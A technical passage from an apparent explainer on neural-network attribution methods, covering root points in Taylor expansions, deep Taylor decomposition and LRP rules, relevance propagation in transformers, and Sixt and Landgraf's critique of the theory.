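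Sixt and Landgraf give three reasons for not expanding a whole network at once: adversarial perturbations, shattered gradients, and the difficulty of the search, which may fail to find a root because the problem is not convex. The small size of linear regions also makes adversarial roots harder to reject, because a root close enough to share the input's region leaves no residual. Such a root could pass a user's checks of the score, conservation, positivity and the residual.

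So far, this claim rests on an argument and one example, which Samek and colleagues show. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan describe only what someone could construct. Research on attacks has produced many measurements of how far an image is from a change of label, but these don't show how often root searches on a large network end at adversarial roots, or how well the resulting heatmaps score.

When Montavon and colleagues searched for nearby roots on handwritten digits, the heatmaps were rather better than the argument would lead us to expect. Measurements by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues in *DeepFool* may explain why. For two small networks that classify single handwritten digits, the change needed to switch the label was on average 11% and 20% as long as the image itself, treating both as lists of numbers. For CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, which were trained on ImageNet, it was 0.27% and 0.19%.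 A 20% change to a digit can be plainly visible and may well remove part of a stroke, while a 0.2% change to a photograph is invisible and can't remove a building. These are old networks, and a change of label is not quite a root, but the gap is large enough that success on digits is weak evidence of success on photographs.

### Why adversarial inputs are so close

The linear calculation shows how small changes can add up, but not why trained networks react to changes that people ignore. It also doesn't fully explain the attacks. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that attacks with many small steps work better than attacks with one large step. If the network were linear around the image, one step would be enough. Researchers still don't agree on why networks are sensitive to these changes.

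According to an older idea, adversarial inputs are unavoidable in high dimensions. In a cube with thousands of dimensions, almost every point of a region that fills less than half the cube lies close to the region's border, so a small change can move it outside. Several proofs build on this fact, but they assume that the images of a class are spread fairly evenly over the space. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested this assumption by estimating the volume of a box around each class. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. When they put their estimates into one of the proofs, the lower bound on the probability of an adversarial input was negative, so the proof guarantees nothing for such images. Adversarial inputs still became easier to find as the images grew. The researchers leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

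Another proposal, from Tanay and Griffin in 2016, is that the border between two classes is tilted relative to the data manifold, so it passes close to the data in directions in which the data hardly vary. The two-feature example shows this on a small scale. Its border, $x_1 + 3x_2 = 0$, is only 0.32 away from the input, but the shortest route to it runs mostly in a direction in which the data don't vary at all.

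Gorton and Lewis look for the cause inside the network. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features share directions in its internal activity, so activating one feature slightly activates others. This interference is small on ordinary inputs, but an attacker can change a target feature a lot by slightly activating many features that interfere with it, and can do this again at every layer. The small effects add up as they do in the pixel calculation, with features in place of pixels. Superposition would also explain why perturbations look like noise, since the features involved have nothing in common except their overlap with the target.

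Gorton and Lewis tested this in a toy network that squeezes 100 features into 20 hidden units. When they made the features rarer, the network packed in more of them and generally became easier to attack. Training on adversarial inputs reduced the packing. In ResNet18, a real image network, they could only test whether adversarial training reduces packing, and only indirectly. They trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a network's internal activity from a few features at a time, and found that these did better on networks with more adversarial training. This fits the hypothesis, but it doesn't show that superposition causes adversarial inputs in real networks. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also links superposition to adversarial inputs.

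Salvatore and colleagues considered the set of all images that a network assigns to a given class with more than 90% confidence. They sampled this set by generating random static and changing it step by step until the network was that confident it showed, say, a cat. They estimated how many dimensions the samples occupy with a measure that equals 1 if all the variation lies along one direction, and the number of input values if the variation is spread evenly over all directions.

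| Network and data | Input values | Dimensions of a network's class | Dimensions of natural images in a class |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 |

Since volume grows exponentially with dimension, the network accepts as cats exponentially many images that no person would. This mismatch has been called "exponential misalignment". The result was much the same for CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text, whether the text was "a photo of a bedroom" or a string of random letters.

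Most points are close to a set that extends in nearly every direction. In a simplified model in which the class is an ellipsoid, the average squared distance from a random image of 3,072 values falls from about 500 for a low-dimensional class to about 50 for one that occupies every dimension. For comparison, the squared distance between two random images is 512. Salvatore and colleagues then compared 18 trained networks and found that the more robust ones had lower-dimensional classes, which were further from random images. Distances from photographs followed the same pattern and were slightly shorter. These distances matter for root searches because a straight line from a photograph to an image that the network confidently assigns to another class must cross a point where the two classes tie, which is a root of the margin. A root is therefore at least as close to the photograph as the other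 class is.

The two measurements are not fully independent, however, because the samples begin as random static, which varies in every direction. If a slight change is enough to make the network confident, the samples are still almost random static, and their estimated dimension will be high for that reason alone. The method would then produce part of the correlation between high dimension and short distance. This would not affect the short distances themselves, but it would weaken the evidence that high dimension causes them.

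Even the most robust networks had classes with about 250 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images. Most of their samples still looked like noise, but people could recognise the animal in a few especially low-dimensional classes, including horse, dog and deer. In a network like that, the smallest change that removes a class might also be recognisable to a person, so an adversarial search could supply a useful reference point.

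## Choosing a root point at every neuron

Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) is a divide-and-conquer method that Montavon and colleagues proposed in 2015. It gives every neuron its own Taylor expansion and root point, so there is no need to search for a root of the whole network. Relevance moves backward from the output to the pixels one layer at a time, which makes DTD a form of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), introduced by Bach and colleagues earlier that year. LRP uses fixed rules to share the output among the neurons of each layer. These rules were mainly heuristic at first, and DTD derives such rules from a choice of root point.

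### The procedure

1. Set the relevance of the output neuron equal to the network's output.
2. Write the relevance of each neuron as a function of the activations in the layer below.
3. Choose a root of that small function, close to the actual activations.
4. Expand the function to first order around the root. Each term is the share of relevance that goes to one neuron in the layer below.
5. For each lower neuron, add up the shares from all the neurons above it. Then go back to step 2, one layer down, until the relevance reaches the pixels.

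If every small expansion conserves relevance, the finished heatmap does too, and the same goes for positivity.

The two-kink function $\max(0, x-1) + \max(0, x-3)$ shows the benefit of choosing a separate root for each neuron. At $x = 5$ the output is 6, and no single root could account for all of it because the expansion had to use the same point for both neurons. DTD first treats the output as the sum of two activations, $a_1 = 4$ and $a_2 = 2$. The roots of $a_1 + a_2$ form a line, but ReLU activations are never negative, so (0, 0) is the only root that the network could produce. Expanding there gives the two neurons relevances of 4 and 2. The function $\max(0, x-1)$ has its nearest root at $x = 1$, with a slope of 1 and a difference of 4, so it passes 4 to the feature. The function $\max(0, x-3)$ has its nearest root at $x = 3$ and passes on 2. The feature receives 6, and there is no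 residual.

### Why a root is easier to find for one neuron

A ReLU neuron with inputs $a$, weights $w$ and bias $b$ computes $\max(0,\, w \cdot a + b)$. This function has only two linear regions, separated by the flat surface $w \cdot a + b = 0$. Any line from the actual inputs to that surface ends at a root, and a short formula gives its position, so finding it doesn't require an iterative search that could fail. The gradient is $w$ everywhere on the active side, so it cannot shatter. A root on the border leaves no residual, however far it is from the input. For a whole network, the root had to be extremely close to the input to share its linear region, and this closeness made adversarial roots so hard to reject.

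Samek, Arras and colleagues, in *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, write that sharing relevance between two adjacent layers is much simpler than sharing it between the network's output and its input. Montavon and colleagues give the example of a cat detector. At the top layers, the method only has to decide which neurons represent the cat, not which pixels do. When it reaches the lower layers, it has already assigned the relevance to the neurons that respond to the cat's location.

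A global search ends at an adversarial root when it follows the gradient of the whole network to a combination of tiny pixel changes that brings the cat score to zero. No step of this procedure follows that gradient, and the user chooses the direction in which to look for each neuron's root. How well this protects against adversarial roots depends on the direction chosen, because a single neuron is a linear function on its active side, and its nearest root has the same formula as the smallest adversarial perturbation of a linear classifier.

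### From a search direction to a rule

Suppose the neuron is active, so that its relevance $R = w \cdot a + b$ is positive. Start at $a$ and move backward along a direction $v$ until the neuron's output reaches zero. The point $a - t\,v$ is a root when $w \cdot a + b - t\,(w \cdot v) = 0$, which gives

$$\tilde{a} = a - \frac{w \cdot a + b}{w \cdot v}\, v$$

The relevance of input $i$ is the difference $a_i - \tilde{a}_i$ multiplied by the slope $w_i$:

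$$R_i = \frac{v_i w_i}{\sum_j v_j w_j}\, R$$

The fractions add up to 1 for any direction with $w \cdot v > 0$, so all such directions satisfy conservation. Positivity requires that no product $v_i w_i$ is negative.

Montavon and colleagues pick a direction by asking which inputs the neuron can receive, then looking for a line or segment that stays within that domain and contains a root. They require biases to be zero or negative because otherwise a neuron with non-negative inputs might have no root. Here $w_i^+$ and $w_i^-$ are the positive and negative parts of a weight. Under each rule, an input's share is the expression in the third column divided by the sum of that expression over all inputs.

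| Rule | Search direction $v_i$ | Share proportional to | Input domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | $w_i$ | $w_i^2$ | any real numbers |
| $z^+$ | $a_i$ if $w_i > 0$, otherwise 0 | $a_i w_i^+$ | non-negative activations |
| $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ | $a_i - l_i$ if $w_i > 0$, $a_i - h_i$ if $w_i < 0$ | $a_i w_i - l_i w_i^+ - h_i w_i^-$ | pixels between $l_i$ and $h_i$ |
| γ | $(1+\gamma)\,a_i$ if $w_i > 0$, otherwise $a_i$ | $a_i (w_i + \gamma w_i^+)$ | non-negative activations |
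| LRP-0 | $a_i$ | $a_i w_i$ | any domain that contains the segment from zero to $a$ |

The $w^2$-rule follows the gradient to the nearest root. It suits a first layer with unrestricted inputs, but in a hidden layer the root can have negative activations, which ReLU neurons never produce.

The $z^+$-rule lowers only the inputs with positive weights. At the far end of the segment, these inputs are all zero and only inhibiting inputs remain, so the neuron is off. The segment must therefore contain a root, and no activation at that root is negative.

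The $z^{\mathcal{B}}$-rule does the same for pixels, whose values have a lower limit $l_i \le 0$ and an upper limit $h_i \ge 0$. Its segment ends at the image that suppresses the neuron most, where each pixel equals $l_i$ if its weight is positive and $h_i$ if its weight is negative.

The γ-rule lowers all the inputs, those with positive weights the most. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives LRP-0, and the rule approaches the $z^+$-rule as γ grows.

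LRP-0 shrinks all inputs in proportion. Without a bias, the neuron's output reaches zero only at the origin, so LRP-0 is the special case with the root at zero. With a negative bias, the neuron switches off before that. (Some versions of LRP-0 still expand around the origin, and the bias then receives a share of its own.)

A common variant, LRP-ε, adds a small number ε to the denominator. According to Samek and colleagues, this amounts to expanding around $\delta a$, where δ is ε divided by the sum of ε and the neuron's output. If the output is 1 and ε is 0.25, the reference point has 20% of each activation. If the neuron has no bias, its output there is also 20% of the original, so the point is not a root, and a fifth of the relevance stays in the zero-order term.

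### One neuron under five rules

For example, a neuron with weights (1, −1) and no bias computes how much its first input exceeds its second. For the inputs (2, 1), its output is 1. Every point with two equal inputs is a root, and each rule gives a different one. The table uses an input range from 0 to 2 for the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$-rule and $\gamma = 1$ for the γ-rule.

| Rule | Direction | Root | Distance | Relevance of input 1 | Relevance of input 2 |
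|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w^2$ | (1, −1) | (1.5, 1.5) | 0.71 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $z^{\mathcal{B}}$ | (2, −1) | (1.33, 1.33) | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| $z^+$ | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| γ | (4, 1) | (0.67, 0.67) | 1.37 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| LRP-0 | (2, 1) | (0, 0) | 2.24 | 2 | −1 |

For the $z^+$-rule, for example, $w \cdot v = 2$, so the root is $(2, 1) - \tfrac{1}{2}(2, 0) = (1, 1)$. Only the first input differs from its value at the root, so it receives all the relevance.

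The relevances in each of the five explanations add up to 1, but even the sign of the second input's relevance differs between them. That input has a negative weight, so LRP-0, which compares it with zero, counts it against the output. The $w^2$-rule compares it with 1.5, and because its value of 1 is lower, counts it in favour. Neither answer is a mistake, because the two rules use different reference points.

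Samek and colleagues use the distances to explain how the rules behave in practice. They attribute LRP-0's noisiness in deep networks to its root at the origin, which is far from the data and likely to bring irrelevant factors into the explanation. They reserve LRP-0 for the very top layers, use LRP-ε in the upper layers, and prefer the γ-rule or similar rules for convolutional layers. But closeness can't be the only criterion, since the $w^2$-rule always has the nearest root.

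The earlier function $x_1 + 3x_2$, with $x_2$ always zero in the data, shows why. At (1, 0), the nearest root gave 90% of the relevance to $x_2$, which never varies. The $z^+$-rule moves only along $x_1$, because $x_2$ is already zero. It ends at (0, 0) and gives relevances of 1 and 0, which is what the user wanted. But if $x_2$ is constant at 0.5 and a bias of −1.5 keeps the output at 1, the $z^+$-rule gives 0.4 to the first feature and 0.6 to the second. The rule keeps activations from going negative, but it does not account for which features vary in the data.

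The direction $w$ does not depend on the input, and $a$ does not depend on the weights. *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) reports that Li and colleagues criticise existing LRP rules for this. They found that using a reference point that depends on the weights changes which evidence is given relevance in the heatmap.

### The relevance model

Step 2 of the procedure is trivial for the output neuron, because its relevance is its output. In lower layers, a neuron's relevance depends on the layer below through both the forward pass up to the output and the backward pass down again. Expanding this complete function would bring back the complexity that DTD is meant to remove.

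DTD therefore replaces it with a *relevance model*, a simple function that approximates the relevance of neuron $k$ as its activation times a constant:

$$R_k \approx a_k c_k = c_k \max\Big(0,\; \sum_j a_j w_{jk} + b_k\Big)$$

When $c_k$ is constant, this is another ReLU neuron, with the original weights and bias multiplied by $c_k$. This factor cancels in the shares, so the rules apply unchanged.

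Montavon, Bach and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Taylor Decomposition of Neural Networks*, justify the approximation by induction. At the output the factor is exactly 1. If the neurons in one layer have relevances of the form $a_k c_k$, the $z^+$-rule gives a neuron $j$ in the layer below

$$R_j = a_j \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{w_{jk}^+}{\sum_i a_i w_{ik}^+}\, R_k}_{c_j}$$

which has the same form. The new factor $c_j$ does depend on $a_j$, but only through sums over many neurons, which dilute the effect.

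How much a change in one activation affects $c_j$ depends on the width of the layer. Suppose there is one neuron above, with weights of 1, a bias of −1 and $c_k = 1$. If the activations below it add up to $S$, then $c_j = (S-1)/S$. With ten activations of 1, raising one of them to 2 increases $c_j$ by about 1%, from 0.90 to 0.91. With only two activations of 1, the same step increases it by a third, from 0.50 to 0.67. The assumption that $c_j$ is nearly constant is therefore more plausible in wide layers.

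The relevance model makes DTD fast because one forward pass records the activations and one backward pass applies the rules, without a search or extra training. Montavon and colleagues also tried a *min-max* model, trained to predict each neuron's relevance from the activations below and the relevances above. It needs training for every network and conserves relevance only up to its prediction error. The training-free version conserves relevance exactly but requires the $z^+$-rule in every layer except the first.

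DTD can also remove the jumps that gradients cause. For the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$, Gradient × Input assigned the whole output to whichever feature was slightly larger. In their 2017 tutorial, Montavon and colleagues write this function, for non-negative inputs, as a network with three hidden neurons: $\max(0, x_1 - x_2)$, $\max(0, x_2 - x_1)$ and $\max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, each with an outgoing weight of ½. At (1.01, 1) these have activations of 0.01, 0 and 2.01, which give relevances of 0.005, 0 and 1.005. The $z^+$-rule passes the 0.005 to $x_1$ and splits the 1.005 almost evenly, for totals of 0.51 and 0.50. At (1, 1.01) the totals are 0.50 and 0.51, so each feature's relevance changes by only 0.01, the same amount as the feature itself.

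### The experiment with pairs of digits

Montavon and colleagues tested the rules in the same experiment as sensitivity analysis and the nearest root, using 28 × 56 pixel images of paired MNIST digits. The network summed the activations of 400 hidden ReLU neurons, and training kept all biases at or below zero. The target output was 100 if the image contained a digit from 0 to 3, and 0 otherwise. Training towards these fixed targets pushes the network to give every image with such a digit about the same amount of relevance to distribute.

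They compared four methods, two of which use a single expansion of the whole function:

| Method | Appearance of the heatmaps | Conserves relevance? |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity analysis | uneven and incomplete, with relevance on the empty border | no |
| Nearest-root Taylor | selective but incomplete | no, much of it is lost |
| DTD, $w^2$-rule | similar to nearest root, but blurred and slightly misaligned | yes |
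| DTD, $z^{\mathcal{B}}$-rule | blurred, but complete and well aligned with the digit | yes |

All four methods placed most of the relevance on the correct digit. To check conservation, Montavon and colleagues plotted the sum of the pixel relevances against the network's output for many images. The nearest-root method lost some relevance because its search accepted any point scoring below a tenth of the original, which could leave up to 10% of the output in the zero-order term. The rest of the loss is residual, because the path to a shared root crosses many neurons' thresholds.

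Conservation follows from the formula for the DTD rules, and an evenly grey heatmap would also conserve the output, so comparing the rules is more informative than checking conservation. The rules differ only in the root point, and the one that kept it within the range of pixel values gave better heatmaps, though these were judged by eye.

The gap widened in a second, deeper network, which had another layer of 400 neurons. Sensitivity analysis and the nearest-root method produced noisy and incomplete heatmaps there. DTD's heatmaps stayed complete and looked much as they did in the first network, with either relevance model.

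Montavon and colleagues then applied the training-free version to CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, using the $z^{\mathcal{B}}$-rule for the pixels and the $z^+$-rule everywhere else. The heatmaps covered whole objects, such as both frogs in one photograph, and mostly ignored distracting structure. They were less clean for overlapping sheep on a background of the same colour, and for a scooter in a busy street. Sensitivity analysis put most of the relevance on a few pixels. The researchers had no nearest-root heatmaps to compare with, because searching for roots of such large networks took too much computation. The experiments show that DTD gives usable heatmaps for photographs, but they compare it directly with a root search only on handwritten digits, where adversarial roots are a smaller problem.

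### Expansion points in transformers

The rules so far depend on ReLU neurons, but most large models are now transformers, which contain operations of a different kind. A transformer processes a text or image as a sequence of *tokens*, such as word fragments or image patches. In its attention layers, each token has a query, a key and a value, which are lists of numbers. The layer multiplies one token's query by the keys of the others to get scores, or *logits*. The *softmax* function then turns these into positive weights that add up to 1:

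$$s_i = \frac{e^{x_i}}{\sum_k e^{x_k}}$$

The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its attention weight. Other layers normalise the activations to a standard scale. LRP needs an expansion point for each of the softmax, the products and the normalisation.

Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, chose a different kind of point for each. Softmax has no root, because its outputs are always positive. They expand it around the actual logits, which gives

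$$R_i = x_i \Big(R_i' - s_i \sum_j R_j'\Big)$$

where $R_i'$ is the relevance of the $i$-th attention weight and $R_i$ that of the $i$-th logit. As Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out, this is Gradient × Input applied to a single layer, and it does not conserve relevance. A constant term absorbs the rest. Achtibat and colleagues defend this on the ground that softmax has a built-in constant, since $N$ logits of zero still produce weights of $1/N$.

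The absorbed part can be large. With logits of (1, 0), the attention weights are 0.73 and 0.27. If all the relevance is on the first weight, the first logit receives 0.27 of it and the second none, so 73% is absorbed. The result also depends on an arbitrary zero point, just as Gradient × Input did when Kindermans and colleagues shifted the pixel values. Adding 1 to both logits leaves the attention weights unchanged, but the relevances become 0.54 and −0.27.

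Still, Achtibat and colleagues found that enforcing conservation was worse. One earlier approach spread the constant term evenly over the logits, and another passed each weight's relevance straight to its own logit. Both can assign relevance to a logit of zero, and the next step divides by almost zero. In one example, their relevances reached about $10^{15}$ in size, while AttnLRP's stayed between −4 and 4.

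For a product of two numbers, AttnLRP gives half the relevance to each factor. Expanding around the actual inputs and dividing the constant term equally produces this rule. It matches the earlier result for $x_1 x_2$ at (1, 1), where averaging over the roots (1, 0) and (0, 1) gave each feature one half.

For normalisation, expanding around the actual input would fail. Multiplying all activations by the same factor hardly changes the normalised output, so almost all of the relevance would go to the constant term. AttnLRP instead expands around zero and discards the constant term, so each activation receives the relevance of its normalised version. This expansion approximates the layer very poorly. The layer divides by the square root of the mean squared activation plus a small constant, typically $10^{-6}$, so its slope at zero is 1,000, while it leaves the scale of ordinary-sized activations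 almost unchanged. The rule still works because, at zero, each output depends on only one input, which receives all of the relevance whatever the slope.

The main alternative is CP-LRP, which Ali and colleagues proposed in 2022. It treats the attention weights as constants and passes relevance only to the values. In the $x_1 x_2$ example, with $x_1$ as the attention weight and $x_2$ as the value, this corresponds to the root (1, 0), where the attention is unchanged and the value is zero, so the value gets all the relevance. The method conserves relevance and avoids the softmax, but it cannot show why the model attended to one token rather than another.

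Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP by replacing tokens in order of relevance and measuring how the output changed. On Wikipedia text with the language model LLaMA 2-7b, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and CP-LRP 7.85, where higher is better. In a question-answering test with the model Mixtral 8x7b, the token that AttnLRP ranked most relevant was part of the correct answer 96% of the time, compared with 50% for CP-LRP. In a vision transformer, the root points of the linear layers made far more difference than the treatment of attention. AttnLRP scored 6.19 and CP-LRP 6.06 when both used the γ-rule in those layers, but CP-LRP scored 2.53 without it.

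A different test favours CP-LRP. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measures how well each method predicts the change in output when one token is removed. With the language model BERT on two collections of film reviews, CP-LRP predicted these changes better. Treating attention as constant helped most in the middle and late layers. The paper suggests that the softmax expansion is partly responsible. When the logits are large but similar, the attention is nearly flat and the local slopes give little information about the effect of removing a token, which could be large.

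You et al. also show that the equal split depends on how the operations in a calculation are grouped. Take the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, the relevances are 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 by 4 first, they are 12, 6 and 6. The function is the same, and setting any one factor to zero changes the output by 24 in both cases. An expansion of the whole function would not depend on the grouping, so the difference comes from expanding each operation separately.

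Both approaches remain in use in 2026. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), *DAVE* holds the attention weights and the normalisation statistics constant, while *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) adopts the AttnLRP rules for models that process both images and text. Nishankar and colleagues chose constant attention for vision transformers that reduce the image's resolution in stages. These transformers contain operations for which AttnLRP has no rule, and using the plain gradient for those operations amounts to expanding around the actual input. With the plain gradient, the relevance in five such networks either dropped to exactly zero deep inside the network or grew to several times its proper size. The heatmaps still did well in tests of whether their highest point falls on the object, because a heatmap has a highest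 point even when its relevances sum to zero.

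## Whether the layer-wise root points are valid

The derivation from Taylor expansions has helped LRP's reputation. In a 2022 overview, Andreas Holzinger and colleagues list this theoretical basis among the method's main advantages and cite it as a reason to trust the explanations. Researchers have also relied on DTD in applied work, for example to validate a model that monitors laboratory mice. But the derivation holds only if the expansions at the individual neurons are valid, and Sixt and Landgraf argue that nothing ensures this. They prove four propositions about the theory and test the roots of the standard rules in a small network.

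### How far away a root may be

The linear regions of a whole network are usually too small to contain a useful root. DTD seemed to avoid this problem because a single ReLU neuron has only two regions, with usable roots on the border between them.

Sixt and Landgraf object that DTD expands a neuron's relevance, which differs from its activation. Below the top of the network, the relevance also contains the slopes of the layers above, and these jump whenever a neuron there switches on or off. Their first proposition is that the linear region of a layer's relevance function is never larger than the linear region of the network from that layer up to the output. They prove this by induction from the top, where the relevance is the output and the two regions coincide. Each step down builds a new relevance function from the slopes of the one above and adds another layer, so the new function keeps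 the existing kinks and gains those of the added layer.

For example, suppose the output is $a + \max(0,\, a-3)$, where $a$ is a neuron's activation. At $a = 5$ the output is 7. The relevance model from the previous section assumes that the neuron's relevance is a constant times its activation, so the constant here is 7/5 = 1.4. The model predicts a relevance of 2.8 at $a = 2$, where the output is only 2. Expanding the true function around the root $a = 0$ accounts for 5 of the 7 and leaves a residual of 2. DTD reports no residual because it expands the model around that root instead of the true function. Sixt and Landgraf conclude that the constant can be correct only while the root stays in the input's linear region, and no step of the procedure keeps it there.

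The proposition covers all the relevances of a layer together, so it doesn't exclude every root outside the input's region. In the earlier function $\max(0, x-1) + \max(0, x-3)$, the input 5 is in the region above 3, but the first neuron has its root at 1. That expansion is exact because the layer above only adds the two activations and has no kinks in the relevant range. For such networks with one hidden layer, Sixt and Landgraf themselves accept any point on the neuron's active side. Montavon and colleagues used one in their first experiment with pairs of digits, so the objection doesn't apply there, but it does apply to their deeper network and to the photograph classifiers.

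### Roots that stay fixed

The second proposition concerns roots that don't move when the input changes slightly. Such roots would be convenient, because the user would have to search only once in each linear region. Sixt and Landgraf prove that the relevances of the input features are then

$$R(x) = R(\tilde{x}) + \nabla f(x) \odot (x - \tilde{x})$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying feature by feature. If $\tilde{x}$ is zero and $R(\tilde{x})$ is zero too, this is Gradient × Input.

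The proof uses the product rule. A neuron's relevance is a slope multiplied by the difference between its activation and the root. The slope is constant within a linear region, and if the root is fixed, the difference changes at the same rate as the activation. So the derivative of the relevance is the slope. Repeating this at every layer multiplies the slopes, and by the chain rule their product is the gradient of the whole network.

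The hidden roots don't appear in the result, so the choice of roots doesn't affect how relevance is distributed among the input features. Researchers already knew this for LRP-0, which matches Gradient × Input in ReLU networks when its roots are at zero. The proposition extends this result to any fixed roots.

It also brings back the instability that DTD was meant to remove. A root may jump at the border of a linear region, where the gradient also jumps. For $\max(x_1, x_2)$, the $z^+$-rule divided the relevance almost evenly between two nearly equal features. With roots fixed at zero, the larger feature would again get all the relevance.

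### Roots that move with the input

Most of the rules use roots that do move. The $z^+$-rule, for instance, finds its root by shrinking some of the current activations. If the root $\tilde{a}$ depends on the activation $a$, the difference $a - \tilde{a}$ no longer changes at the same rate as $a$. For a layer with one neuron, the slope passed down to the next expansion is multiplied by

$$1 - \frac{d\tilde{a}}{da}$$

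With several neurons, a table of derivatives called the Jacobian replaces the single derivative. The theory hardly restricts how the root moves, even though it restricts where the root is, so the user can make the Jacobian almost anything. This is the third proposition, and Sixt and Landgraf conclude from it that DTD can justify any explanation.

A very simple function is enough to show how this works. Take $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$ with positive features, and compute it with two hidden neurons whose activations are $a_1 = x_1$ and $a_2 = x_2$. At the input (1, 1) the output is 2. With fixed roots at zero, each feature receives 1, as anyone would expect. Now choose this root for the output neuron:

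$$\tilde{a} = (a_1 - 2a_2 + 1,\;\; 2a_2 - a_1 - 1)$$

Its two entries always add up to zero, so it is a root for every input. At (1, 1) it is the point (0, 0), just as before. Subtracting it from the activations gives the relevances of the hidden neurons:

| Hidden neuron | Relevance as a function of the input | Value at (1, 1) | Root used | Passed to $x_1$ | Passed to $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
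| 1 | $2x_2 - 1$ | 1 | (1, ½) | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | $x_1 - x_2 + 1$ | 1 | (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |

The second feature receives the entire output of 2 and the first receives nothing. Every expansion is exact and every step conserves relevance. Swapping the two features in the construction would give the opposite answer. The first hidden neuron receives no signal from $x_2$, but all of that neuron's relevance goes to $x_2$ because we made its root point depend on the other neuron's activation.

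Nobody would choose such a root in practice, and a ban on negative activations would exclude it for most inputs near (1, 1), because one of its entries is negative. The ban leaves (0, 0) as the only root for this output neuron. But a neuron with a negative weight can still have many permitted roots. For the earlier neuron with weights (1, −1) and inputs (2, 1), every point $(t, t)$ with $t \ge 0$ is a root and gives relevances of $2-t$ and $t-1$. At $t = 100$, these are −98 and 99.

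The $z^+$-rule is a fixed formula that always returns the same heatmap for the same network and input, so the proposition doesn't mean that the heatmaps people use are arbitrary. In practice, the relevance model also ignores the extra term, because it treats the factor $c_k$ as constant. The proposition does refute the idea that Taylor's theorem shows this heatmap to be the correct one. Sixt and Landgraf compare DTD with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Four axioms uniquely determine the Shapley values, while DTD has no such set of axioms.

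### Smooth activation functions

One possible solution is to replace ReLU with a smooth function such as softplus, $\log(1 + e^x)$, which looks like ReLU with the kink rounded off. There are then no borders between regions, so the root can be anywhere, but a good approximation may need a great many higher-order terms.

The fourth proposition describes a further obstacle, which is that derivatives accumulate across layers. Each expansion uses the derivative of the relevance function above it, which already contains a derivative from the layer above that. In a ReLU network, the extra derivatives vanish because the slopes are constant within a region. With a smooth activation they remain, and a network with $n$ layers produces derivatives of order $n$. Sixt and Landgraf consider it unclear how these higher-order derivatives behave, and note that they also remain in transformers, which contain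 smooth operations such as softmax.

The terms vanish if the roots are fixed, because the slope at a fixed root doesn't change with the input. Another drawback of softplus is that it is always greater than zero, so a softplus neuron has reference points but no root.

### Where the roots lie in a small network

To test the roots directly, Sixt and Landgraf built a network with three ReLU layers, ten inputs and ten neurons in each layer. They gave it random weights and biases of zero or less, as Montavon and colleagues had recommended, and didn't train it. They then drew 1,000 random inputs for which the output was above 0.1 and calculated the roots under LRP-0, the γ-rule with γ = 1, the $w^2$-rule and the $z^+$-rule.

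The network's gradient at each root was compared with its gradient at the input. Two points in the same linear region must have the same gradient. Points in different regions can have the same gradient by chance, so this comparison can make the roots look better than they are, but not worse.

All the roots should have had the same gradient as the input, but none of the four rules reached 100%, and under the γ-rule only 38.70% of the roots met this condition. Sixt and Landgraf also checked whether moving from the input to the root changed the network's output. Under the γ-rule, 13.85% of the roots gave exactly the same output as the input, so the difference between those roots and the input cannot explain the output.

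A single counterexample refutes a general guarantee, even if it comes from an untrained network, but it doesn't show how often the roots fail in a real image classifier. Sixt and Landgraf expect more failures in deeper networks, because these can have far more linear regions. Wider layers might reduce the failures. In the earlier calculation, the factor $c_j$ changed much less when the layer had more active neurons, and the network tested here had only ten neurons per layer.

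The experiment also doesn't measure how much error the invalid roots cause. A root in a neighbouring region with almost the same slopes might leave only a small residual, but it fails the test just as a root with completely different slopes does. The test would also reject the root at 1 in the two-kink example, although the expansion there is exact.

To find a neuron's root, the published pseudocode divides the neuron's relevance by $w \cdot v$, where $v$ is the search direction, but the formula in the main text divides the neuron's activation instead. The two agree only if the factor $c_j$ is 1, which is true for the output neuron but not in general. If a neuron has an activation of 2 and a relevance of 1, the pseudocode stops halfway to the border, where the neuron's output is still 1. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, some of the tested points were not roots of the neurons. This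 would affect the percentages, but not the argument that nothing in the rules keeps a root in the right region.

### Heatmaps that ignore the upper layers

A strange result about the heatmaps prompted the study. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) examined eight methods that pass relevance backward through a network with modified rules, including DTD and LRP. They used a test that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, which resets some of the network's trained parameters to their initial values and checks whether the heatmap changes. It should change, because the network no longer computes the same thing. Sixt and colleagues found that for every method except DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference input, the explanations did not depend on the later layers' parameters. They list PatternAttribution among the methods that failed,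 although it was the only attribution method unaffected by the shifted pixel values in the tests of Kindermans and colleagues.

This happens because of how the shares combine from layer to layer. We can write one backward step as a matrix where each column contains the shares that one upper neuron gives to the neurons below it. Under the $z^+$-rule, no share is negative and each column sums to 1. Going down two layers multiplies two of these matrices. Each column of the product is a weighted average of the lower matrix's columns. These averages are closer together than the original columns, so the columns become more alike with each layer.

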